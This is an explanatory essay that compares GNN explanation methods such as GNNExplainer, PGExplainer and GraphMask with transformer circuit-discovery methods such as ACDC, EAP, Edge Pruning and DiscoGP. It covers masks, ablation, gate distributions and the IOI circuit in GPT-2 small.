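# What graph neural network explanation methods teach about finding circuits in transformers

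## Subgraphs of an input and subgraphs of a model

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a graph of a molecule, for example, the nodes might be atoms and the edges bonds. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Both compute their outputs through long chains of learned arithmetic that are hard to understand by inspection, and researchers in both fields look for a small part that accounts for a given output. For a GNN, that part is usually a piece of the input, such as a few of the molecule's bonds, while for a transformer it is usually a piece of the model, called a circuit. To describe circuits, researchers represent the model as a graph of components that feed into one another. Work on circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt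 to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks.

The procedures for explaining a GNN and finding a circuit in a transformer look similar. A researcher assigns each edge a number, 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it, puts a replacement where the removed edges were, and checks how much of the output is preserved. These numbers form an edge mask, which is hard if it holds only 0s and 1s and soft if it may also hold values in between. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) treats circuit finding as a graph-learning problem and adapts PGExplainer, a tool for explaining GNNs, to transformers. Whether the lessons of GNN explanation also apply to transformers depends on what each search removes.

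### Message passing and the explanation subgraph

A GNN stores a vector of numbers for each node and revises all of these vectors once per layer. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, splits a layer into three steps, which fit into one formula:

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = \phi\Big(h_i^{\ell},\ \bigoplus_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \psi\big(h_i^{\ell}, h_j^{\ell}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of node $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of its neighbours. The function $\psi$ builds a message from each neighbour $j$. The operation $\bigoplus$ merges the messages regardless of their order, for example by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and $\phi$ combines the result with the node's old vector to give the new one. Both $\psi$ and $\phi$ are small neural networks, and the same two are used for every node and edge. This process is called message passing. After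 one layer a node's vector depends on its immediate neighbours, and after $L$ layers it depends on everything within $L$ steps.

It follows that only the edges within reach of a node can affect the GNN's prediction for that node. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, start from this fact. Their method takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions and returns a small subgraph of the node's neighbourhood, together with a few node features, as the part most responsible for the prediction. Such a subgraph is an explanation subgraph. (Ying and colleagues call the neighbourhood itself a "computation graph", a phrase that has a different meaning in work on transformers.)

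Real graphs seldom come with a known reason for each label, so the standard test of an explainer uses a synthetic graph. Ying and colleagues grow a random graph of 300 nodes by the Barabási–Albert rule, under which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many edges. They attach 80 copies of a five-node "house", a square with a triangular roof, to randomly chosen nodes, and then add random edges as noise. The GNN has to classify every node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. The nodes have no useful features, so the GNN can only predict the labels from the pattern of connections.

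For a node at the top of a roof, the right explanation is the house around it. Ying and colleagues grade an explainer as they would a classifier of edges, so it does well if it scores the edges of that house above the other edges nearby. They make the test somewhat easier by setting the explanation's size in advance to that of the true house. On real data, they have to rely on outside knowledge instead. In a set of 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, the method picks out carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already knew to be mutagenic.

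### The transformer as a graph

A transformer's input is a plain sequence, but the model's structure can serve as a graph. The model first turns each token into a vector. Every layer then adds to that vector through attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the token's stream. An MLP block works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next, and computes probabilities from the logits.

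Since the residual stream is a sum, the input of any component splits cleanly into the contributions of everything before it. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output $y_i$ of component $i$ as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the initial token vector and $f_i$ is whatever the component computes. Each term inside the brackets corresponds to one edge, the path by which component $j$ feeds component $i$. An edge can span many layers, because what an early head adds to the stream is still part of the sum at the end. The components and these edges together make up the computation graph.

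The graph is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in its graph. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million for CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times bigger. Both counts treat a head as having three separate inputs: the query and the key, which determine the weights over tokens, and the value, which determines what the head moves.

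The same model can be represented by other graphs, and Conmy and colleagues make choosing one an explicit step of their procedure. A researcher can use a node for every neuron, or a separate node for each head at each token position, and the resulting circuit depends on this choice. Someone explaining a GNN usually doesn't have to choose, because the graph is part of the data.

### A circuit for indirect object identification

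The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple way to solve it is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

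Wang and colleagues measure success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, though stricter scoring and other prompt sets give lower figures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, report 92% when the right name has to be the model's most likely next token, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. That last paper uses IOI partly because the model sometimes fails at it, and partly because the answer is a single token and the template is easy to vary.

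Finding the components responsible requires a comparison. The prompt under study is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is an altered version that lacks the feature of interest, and the model's internal values on it serve as replacements. Wang and colleagues keep the sentence but fill it with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar is intact, but no name repeats and there is no longer one right answer. They then replace what a head sends along one particular path with what it sends on the corrupted prompt, and look for a large change in the logit difference. Starting from the output and working backwards, they arrive at 26 heads in seven classes. Three classes do most of the work:

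- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-Inhibition Heads act at the last token. They pick up that signal and steer the next group of heads away from "John" (the S stands for subject).
- Name Mover Heads also act at the last token. They attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

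With help from Previous Token Heads, Induction Heads provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the correct name's score, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes, and Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying if the ordinary Name Movers are disabled. Separate experiments support these labels, as does the tracing. For instance, when Wang and colleagues simulated a Name Mover attending fully to a name, that name was among its five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

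The 26 heads make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. With the other heads knocked out, the model keeps 87% of its logit difference. However, the account has a large gap because Wang and colleagues left every MLP block in place, and the model cannot do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first layer are missing.

### Four ways to remove a component

To "knock out" a head means to put something else where its output was, because the components after it still need an input. This is ablation. (Many papers call it activation patching, especially when the replacement comes from another prompt.) Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the main variants formally. Write $A(x)$ for the output of a component on prompt $x$. The replacement is then one of the following:

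- zero ablation: the value 0;
- mean ablation: the average $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ over many prompts $X'$;
- resample ablation: the value $A(X')$ from one other prompt;
- optimal ablation: the constant $a^*$ that keeps the model's predictions, averaged over the task, as close as possible to those of the intact model.

For example, a Name Mover Head's output on the clean prompt carries "Mary". Zero ablation removes that output entirely. Mean ablation keeps whatever the head's outputs have in common, perhaps the information that a name comes next, but loses which name it is. Resampling may insert "Alice". The optimal constant has no simple interpretation, and Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

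The information a mean preserves depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over their three-name prompts because every IOI prompt repeats a name, and an average over IOI prompts would have preserved that clue. Resampling also has a paired form, in which each clean prompt is matched with a corrupted one that usually differs in only a few tokens. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation and distinguish it from the other variants because this overlap means the replacement can still carry information about the clean prompt. In the other variants, the replacement is independent of the prompt.

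Most automated circuit methods use the paired form. Conmy and colleagues first run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every internal value. Then they run it on the clean prompt, substituting the stored values on every edge outside the proposed circuit. The circuit passes if the output stays close to that of the intact model. Mueller and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt also largely defines the task. If it only replaces one name with a random one, the circuit has to account for how the model chooses the right name over a random name, which is a different question from how the model produces the right name at all. Ablation of any kind may also distort the model it is supposed to explain.

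### The two problems side by side

At the level of a single edge the two fields use almost the same equation. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, introduce an explainer called GraphMask, which replaces the message $m$ on a GNN's edge with

$$\tilde{m} = z\,m + (1-z)\,b$$

where $z$ is the mask value and $b$ is a learned vector, one for each layer. Bhaskar and colleagues replace the contribution $y_j$ on a transformer's edge with $z\,y_j + (1-z)\,\tilde{y}_j$, where $\tilde{y}_j$ is the same component's output on the corrupted prompt. Ying and colleagues do something simpler. They multiply the adjacency matrix, the table that records which nodes are neighbours, by the mask, so that a removed edge just disappears. The table compares the three.

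| | Explanation subgraph (Ying and colleagues) | Per-layer GNN mask (Schlichtkrull and colleagues) | Circuit (Bhaskar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mask covers | Edges of the input graph, with one value for all layers | Edges of the input graph, with a separate value at each layer | Edges between the model's heads and MLP blocks |
| What fills the gap | Nothing | A learned vector | The component's output on the corrupted prompt |
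| One input or a whole task | One prediction | A mask for each input, from one function trained on many inputs | One mask for all prompts of a task |
| Output to preserve | The probability of one class | The model's prediction, within a set tolerance | The probabilities of the next token, on average over prompts |

The most important difference is in the top row: a GNN explainer usually masks data, while a circuit method masks the model. Removing a bond from a molecule leaves a graph that the GNN can process as usual, even if it may be an odd molecule. A transformer has no equivalent of a missing bond because every head writes something on every prompt. Anyone who cuts an edge therefore has to choose what value to send along it instead, so a failure that comes from deleting edges in a graph may take another form in a transformer or not arise at all.

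An explanation subgraph also differs from a circuit in that it cannot identify any part of the model, because a GNN applies the same functions $\psi$ and $\phi$ on every edge. A chemist can learn from the subgraph that the NO₂ group mattered and judge whether that is plausible, but cannot learn what the GNN did with the group. A circuit identifies the parts of the model that performed the computation, but nobody knows in advance which heads in GPT-2 should find a repeated name, so the evidence for a circuit has to come almost entirely from further experiments on the model.

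GNN explanations usually cover one input, while transformer circuits mostly cover a task. In their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) found only one method that explained a GNN's general behaviour. It generates graph patterns typical of a class, which need not occur in any real graph. All the other methods explained one input at a time. For circuits, Bhaskar and colleagues look for the sparse set of edges that comes closest to the full model on average over a collection of clean and corrupted pairs. Quite different subgraphs may match the model's output on a single input. Requiring a mask to work on many prompts rules out some that match only by chance, but a good average can hide prompts that the model handles differently.

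Per-layer masks are the closest that GNN explanation comes to a circuit. If every node is copied at every layer, each message becomes an edge from one layer to the next. This unrolled graph represents the GNN's computation on that input, and GraphMask selects a subgraph of it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied the method to a three-layer GNN that answers questions by linking mentions of entities across documents. About half of the edges that GraphMask kept were in the first layer, and it kept coreference edges, which join expressions that refer to the same thing, only in that layer. A single mask over the input graph could not have shown this. However, the unrolled nodes are still pieces of the input, and the selected subgraph changes from one input to the next.

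Graph neural networks and transformers are also formally related. Joshi shows that self-attention is message passing on a graph in which every token is a neighbour of every other, with the attention weights setting the strength of each message. But that graph connects tokens, whereas the graph behind a circuit connects heads and MLP blocks, so the equivalence alone does not make the two explanation problems the same. For example, *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the equivalence to trace how information flows among input nodes. To do this, it averages over all the heads in a layer, which removes the distinctions between heads that a circuit records.

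## Learning a mask over edges

A graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ subgraphs, so no method can try them all. A molecule with 30 bonds has about a billion, and GPT-2 small has 32,000 edges. Most explainers avoid this search by using a soft mask. The model's output then changes smoothly with the mask, so gradient descent can adjust all the mask values at once while the model's weights stay fixed. Afterward, the explainer has to turn the mask values into a choice of edges.

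### GNNExplainer's soft mask

Ying and colleagues take the objective of GNNExplainer from information theory. If $Y$ is the model's label and $G_S$ a candidate subgraph, they look for the subgraph that maximises the mutual information

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the model is already trained. The task is therefore to find a small subgraph on which the model is as certain as possible.

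What the program actually minimises is some way from this formula. Ying and colleagues first treat the subgraph as random, with each edge present independently of the others. Then, instead of averaging the model's output over many random graphs, they run the model once on the average graph, in which an edge can be 40% present. This shortcut gives a valid bound only if the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the graph. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks violate this assumption, and justify the step by the quality of the explanations. Finally, they replace the entropy with the log-probability of a single class $y$, usually the one the model predicted. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give the loss that most implementations use:

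$$\mathcal{L}(\omega) = -\log P(y \mid G_\omega) + \alpha \sum_e \omega_e + \beta H(\omega)$$

Here $\omega_e$ is the mask value of edge $e$, and $G_\omega$ is the graph with its edges weighted by the mask. The second term is a size penalty, which pushes every edge towards 0 equally. The third is an entropy penalty, which is highest when every mask value is 0.5 and zero when every value is 0 or 1. The values start at about 0.5 on average, where the entropy penalty has no slope. He and colleagues infer that the first step of gradient descent tends to determine whether an edge's mask value ends up near 0 or 1, because the entropy penalty then pushes the value further in the same direction.

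GNNExplainer runs this optimisation separately for each prediction, for 100 to 300 steps. It then applies the highest cutoff on the mask values that leaves an explanation of at least a preset size, and keeps the connected part containing the node being explained.

*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this objective captures sufficiency, meaning that the subgraph alone is enough to produce the prediction. The subgraph is unnecessary if the rest of the graph would support the same prediction, but GNNExplainer's loss doesn't penalize this.

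### Evidence for and against a class

GNNExplainer's loss rewards a high probability for one class, so removing an edge that lowers that probability improves the loss. In a GNN with a single linear layer, the score of a class is a sum with one contribution from each neighbour, and He et al. prove that the best subgraph contains exactly the edges with positive contributions. For deeper networks, they consider one edge at a time. Let $z$ be the score of the predicted class. If $\partial z / \partial \omega_e$ is positive for every mask value $\omega_e$ between 0 and 1, then raising $\omega_e$ always raises the probability of the class, so the best value is 1. If the gradient is always negative, the best value is 0. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so weak evidence gets the same mask value as strong evidence.

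He and colleagues test this on graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey. A one-layer linear GNN learns to tell with perfect accuracy whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. When the answer is "red", edges from red neighbours support it, edges from blue neighbours count against it, and edges from grey neighbours are irrelevant. GNNExplainer keeps the red edges and sets both the blue and the grey ones to 0, so its user can't tell opposing evidence from no evidence. A much simpler rule, which keeps every edge whose gradient exceeds 0.001, gives almost the same masks, with an average cosine similarity to GNNExplainer's of 0.998, where 1 means identical up to scale.

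The size penalty is part of the cause. A grey edge has almost no effect on the score, so without the penalty its mask value would stay near where it started, while the blue edges would fall to 0. With the penalty, the grey edges fall to 0 too. To fix this, He and colleagues propose running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as the target, which makes it keep the blue edges and drop the red ones. Subtracting the second mask from the first gives a close match to the raw gradients, with a similarity of 0.974.

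The match with the simple rule is looser in more complex models. In a four-layer GNN that predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node, the similarity is 0.85. In node classification on real datasets, few gradients change sign as an edge's mask value goes from 1 to 0, so the proposition's condition mostly holds. In graph classification, almost all the gradients change sign. The analysis also treats edges individually, so it can miss pairs of edges that matter only in combination.

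A transformer circuit can contain opposing evidence too. The Negative Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit lower the score of the correct name, so training a mask only to raise that name's probability would favor cutting them. Comparing the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's helps prevent this, because the loss then also penalizes a circuit for being more confident than the model. The protection is incomplete, since removing a supporting edge and an opposing edge that cancel out makes the circuit smaller without changing its output.

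### When a soft mask has no hard counterpart

Suppose a model computes the score $m_1 + m_2 - 1.2$ from two messages and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Both messages equal 1, so the unmasked score is 0.8. With mask values of 1.0 and 0.4, the score is $1.0 + 0.4 - 1.2 = 0.2$, and the answer is still "yes". Thresholding the mask at 0.5 changes its values to 1 and 0, which lowers the score to $-0.2$ and changes the answer to "no".

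The soft mask in this example doesn't approximate any good hard mask of similar size, because the only hard mask that gives "yes" keeps both messages. A size penalty favours the soft solution, whose values sum to 1.4 instead of 2. The entropy penalty can make this worse by pushing a value of 0.4 towards 0, when it should be 1. A cutoff of 0.3 would have worked here, but the right cutoff depends on the constant 1.2, which someone explaining a real network doesn't know.

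Soft masks can mislead because they scale messages down without removing them, and later layers can still use a faint message. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found this in a GNN for semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. The GNN has soft gates that multiply each message by a number between 0 and 1, with an average of only 0.16. Deleting the messages whose gates were more than one standard deviation below the mean removed 42% of the edges and lowered the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, by 16.1%, so a low gate did not reliably mean that a message was unimportant. These gates are part of the model rather than an explainer, but the values in an explainer's soft mask may likewise be a poor ranking of importance.

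### Random gates

One way to narrow the gap is to make the mask random during training, so that the model mostly sees edges that are nearly on or nearly off. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, do this in PGExplainer. They also train a single small network to score the edges of many graphs, which makes PGExplainer an amortised explainer: the cost of training is spread over all the inputs it will explain. To explain the prediction for node $v$, the network computes a score for the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$:

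$$\gamma_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([h_i^L;\ h_j^L;\ h_v^L]\big)$$

The inputs are the GNN's final-layer vectors for the three nodes. (For a prediction about a whole graph, $h_v^L$ drops out.) PGExplainer then draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and sets the gate to

$$s_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \gamma_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the binary concrete distribution. When the temperature $\tau$ is low, the gate behaves almost like a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma_{ij})$. All the randomness comes from $u$, so gradients can still flow back to $\gamma_{ij}$ and from there to the scoring network.

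PGExplainer's loss sums, over many inputs, the cross-entropy between the GNN's original class probabilities and its probabilities on the sampled graph, and adds size and entropy penalties like those in GNNExplainer. The cross-entropy is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree, so unlike GNNExplainer's loss, it doesn't reward extra confidence. PGExplainer then ranks the edges by $\gamma_{ij}$ and keeps the top ones.

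PGExplainer needs no further training to explain a new graph, and Luo and colleagues measured speeds up to 108 times those of GNNExplainer. They also report better explanations. GNNExplainer had succeeded on mutagenic molecules, but in one of their examples it picked out the carbon rings and only part of an NO₂ group, while PGExplainer found both NO₂ groups. Carbon rings are also common in harmless molecules, so they don't distinguish mutagenic ones.

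GraphMask also trains a scoring network on many inputs, but it sets a separate gate for each edge at each layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the network only what the GNN has at that layer, which is the current vectors of the two nodes and the message between them. This restriction is meant to prevent hindsight bias, in which an explainer chooses edges because they happen to give the known output. PGExplainer's network instead takes final-layer vectors, which already reflect the outcome.

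The gates also differ. A binary concrete gate can come close to 0 but never reaches it, so a removed edge still leaks a little of its message. GraphMask uses the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues developed for pruning neural networks. It stretches the sampled value $s$ to an interval slightly wider than 0 to 1, from $l$ to $r$, and clips whatever falls outside:

$$z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ s\,(r-l) + l)\big)$$

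The gate is then often exactly 0 or 1. With $\tau = 1/3$, $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$, a gate with $\gamma = 0$ is exactly 0 in 31% of draws, exactly 1 in 31%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest. At $\gamma = -3$, it is exactly 0 in 90% of draws.

These exact zeros allow GraphMask to count edges. GNNExplainer's size penalty charges the same for two edges at 0.5 as for one edge at 1. GraphMask instead penalises the expected number of gates that aren't 0, known as the expected $L_0$ norm. Each gate contributes the probability

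$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\gamma - \tau \log\frac{-l}{r}\right)$$

which is a smooth function of $\gamma$, so gradient descent can reduce it.

The last part of GraphMask is a constraint on the output. Schlichtkrull and colleagues look for the fewest edges that keep the output within a tolerance $\beta$ of the original:

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{\pi,\, b}\ \sum_{\text{inputs}} \Big( \sum_{e,\,k} P(z_e^{(k)} \neq 0) + \lambda\,(D - \beta) \Big)$$

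Here $\pi$ stands for the weights of the scoring network, $b$ for the learned vectors that replace removed messages, $k$ for the layer, and $D$ for the divergence between the original and the masked output. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the divergence is above the tolerance, which discourages further removals, and falls once the divergence is below it. Training starts with the gates open and adds them one layer at a time, from the top layer down. On the question-answering GNN, GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell by 0.4%. Five runs with different random seeds agreed fairly well on which edges to keep, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

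In the two-message example, random gates remove the advantage of settling at 0.4. If a gate is fully open in 40% of draws and closed in the rest, the model gives the wrong answer most of the time, so the loss pushes the gate open. Some of the gap between training and the final mask remains, because some draws still fall between 0 and 1. The gates are also drawn independently, while the final explanation is a single combination that may have been rare in training. If either of two edges is enough for the right answer and both gates are open slightly less than half the time, a threshold of 0.5 removes both edges. The only sure check is to run the model again with the final hard mask.

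### Searching with whole edges and nodes

A search that tests only hard subgraphs has no such gap. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proposes one called SubgraphX, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from Go programs. The root of the tree is the whole input graph, each move deletes nodes, and a branch ends when the subgraph is small enough. The search scores each move by how good the subgraphs it has led to so far are, and adds a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. It considers only connected subgraphs, which Yuan and colleagues argue are easier for people to understand than scattered edges.

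SubgraphX scores a subgraph $G_i$ by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players:

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The subgraph counts as one player and each node outside it as another, and $P$ is the set of all players. The bracket is the change in the GNN's prediction $f$ when the subgraph joins a group $S$ of other nodes, and the sum is a weighted average of this change over all possible groups. The score therefore reflects how the subgraph interacts with its surroundings, whereas GNNExplainer evaluates a subgraph only by what the model does with it in isolation. Computing the score takes many model runs for each candidate, so SubgraphX includes only nodes close enough to exchange messages with the subgraph and samples groups at random.

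The main hard search for transformers is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), by Conmy and colleagues. It is much simpler than a tree search:

1. Start with the full computation graph and go through the components from the output back towards the input.
2. For each edge into the current component, replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. If the output moves away from the full model's by less than a set threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

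ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place and never reconsiders a removal, so the result can depend on the order in which it visits the edges. In the two-message example it would keep both messages, since losing either one flips the answer. ACDC is slow because the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues needed more than five hours to run it on GPT-2 small with 200 IOI prompts, and more than eleven hours with 400.

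### Estimating every edge from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate tests by estimating all their results at once. As before, $y_j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ are the outputs of component $j$ on the clean and corrupted prompts. Let $x_i$ be the total input of component $i$. Replacing the edge from $j$ to $i$ changes that input by $\tilde{y}_j - y_j$, so the change in any measure $\mathcal{L}$ of the output is approximately

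$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{ji} \approx (\tilde{y}_j - y_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}$$

EAP computes every term for every edge from two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. It then ranks the edges by their scores and keeps the top ones. Bhaskar and colleagues ran EAP on the same 200 prompts in 21 seconds.

This estimate is closely related to the edge gradients that He and colleagues studied. If $z_{ji}$ is a mask value that blends the clean and corrupted contributions, as in Bhaskar and colleagues' masks, EAP's score is minus the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $z_{ji}$ when the edge is fully present. He and colleagues prove that in a linear GNN with separate masks for each layer, the gradient of an edge equals the exact effect of deleting it. By the same algebra, EAP would be exact if everything after the edge were linear. Attention and MLP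 blocks are nonlinear, and the error can be large when removing the edge moves a component's input into a range where the component responds differently.

The integrated-gradients form, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average. It moves the vectors of the input tokens in $m$ steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and computes the gradient at each step:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{ji} \approx (\tilde{y}_j - y_j) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{e} + \frac{k}{m}(e - \tilde{e})}$$

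where $e$ and $\tilde{e}$ are the clean and corrupted token vectors. The average helps when the gradient at the clean prompt is unusually flat. An extreme case arises if $\mathcal{L}$ is the divergence from the model's own output. That divergence is 0 when nothing has been removed, which is its minimum, so its gradient there is 0 and plain EAP gives every edge a score of 0. EAP therefore needs another measure, such as the logit difference.

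Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried integrated gradients on GNN edges by varying the edges' strength. They warn that in a deep GNN, edges at partial strength in the upper layers weaken the gradients that reach the lower ones. On the question-answering GNN, the method gave the bottom layer only 11.3% of the total importance, although dropping that layer reduced accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. EAP-IG leaves every edge at full strength and varies the prompt, so it should avoid this distortion.

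### Learned masks on transformers

Subnetwork Probing (2021), the earliest learned-mask method in this group, learns a gate for every weight inside the attention heads and MLP blocks, according to *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024). Conmy and colleagues used a version with one gate per component. A mask over weights can be very sparse without giving a simple circuit. In Yu and colleagues' run on IOI, the mask kept only 1.87% of the weights, but these were spread over 93.6% of the components, and every edge remained.

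Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, puts the gates on the edges. It solves

$$\min_{C}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[D(p_G \,\|\, p_C)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \geq c$$

where $p_G$ and $p_C$ are the next-token probabilities of the full model and of the circuit, and $c$ is the share of edges to remove. GraphMask fixes how far the output may move and minimises the number of edges. Edge Pruning does the reverse. Its gates are hard concrete, like GraphMask's, and a Lagrangian term again enforces the constraint. The final circuit consists of the edges whose gates are above a threshold such as 0.5.

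With gates on edges alone, training tended to stall while too many edges were left, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a gate for each component that can close all of its outgoing edges at once. The method also needs a lot of memory. In an ordinary transformer every component reads the same running total, but here each one reads its own mixture of clean and corrupted contributions, so the program has to store all earlier outputs separately. For CodeLlama-13B this took 32 H100 GPUs.

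Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 small, using a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. They removed 96.6% of the edges with each method. The table gives the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. A perfect match would give 0, and guessing between the two names would give 0.69.

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
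| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

On graphs, He and colleagues found that the sign of a gradient often reproduces what GNNExplainer learns through hundreds of steps. The table suggests that this shortcut doesn't carry over to circuits, at least when nearly all the edges must be removed. This is probably because EAP scores each edge with all the others in place, whereas an edge's value in a small circuit depends on which other edges remain. The learned mask's advantage was smaller on easier tasks, such as IOI with a single template. The comparison also comes from the Edge Pruning paper itself, covers one small model and doesn't include EAP-IG.

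Yu and colleagues' method, DiscoGP, learns gates for weights and edges together. It draws a soft random value for each gate, as PGExplainer does, but rounds it to 0 or 1 before running the model. Rounding has no useful gradient, so in the backward pass DiscoGP uses the gradient of the soft value as if no rounding had happened. This trick is called a straight-through estimator. The model therefore never sees a partial edge, at the cost of gradients that are only approximately right. The loss has three parts:

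$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term is the negative log-probability that the circuit gives to the model's own answer. Like GNNExplainer's loss, it keeps falling as the circuit becomes more confident, so it gives no reason to keep components that lower that answer's probability. The second term, which GNNExplainer lacks, tests whether the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient. It runs the complement, which is the model without the circuit, and pushes its predictions towards an even spread over the possible answers. The third term penalises open gates.

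On IOI, DiscoGP's circuit kept 2.03% of the edges and 1.79% of the weights and chose the right name every time. Its complement, the rest of the model, was right 49.2% of the time, which is about chance. On a grammar task that requires choosing between forms such as "themselves" and "herself", the complement was right only 26% of the time. This is well below chance, so the complement still carried information about the answer but tended to choose the wrong form.

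Training a mask adjusts many numbers, so it may build a mechanism instead of finding one. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) tested this in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, while applying DiscoGP to speech models. As a control, they learned masks for a copy of the speech model HuBERT with random weights and a random, fixed output layer. On a 15-vowel task, the masked random network reached 77.3% accuracy and the masked pretrained one reached 89.2%. Wei and colleagues take the difference as evidence that pretraining leaves real circuits to be found. But the control also shows that a mask can turn random weights into a fairly good classifier, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that a circuit existed beforehand. The risk is probably greatest for masks over weights, which have far more adjustable numbers than masks over edges.

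### Shared designs and their origins

The learned masks of the two fields differ mainly in the choices below.

| Method | What sets the gates | Gate values in training | Output to preserve | Control of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | A free number per edge, for each input | Between 0 and 1 | Probability of one class | Penalty on the sum of the mask |
| PGExplainer | A network shared by all inputs | Random, close to 0 or 1 at low temperature | All class probabilities | Penalty on the size of the mask |
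| GraphMask | A network shared by all inputs | Random, often exactly 0 or 1 | The output, within a tolerance | Expected number of open gates |
| Edge Pruning | A free number per edge, for each task | Random, often exactly 0 or 1 | All next-token probabilities | Target share of edges to remove |
| DiscoGP | A free number per edge and per weight, for each task | Exactly 0 or 1 | Probability of the model's answer | Penalty on open gates |

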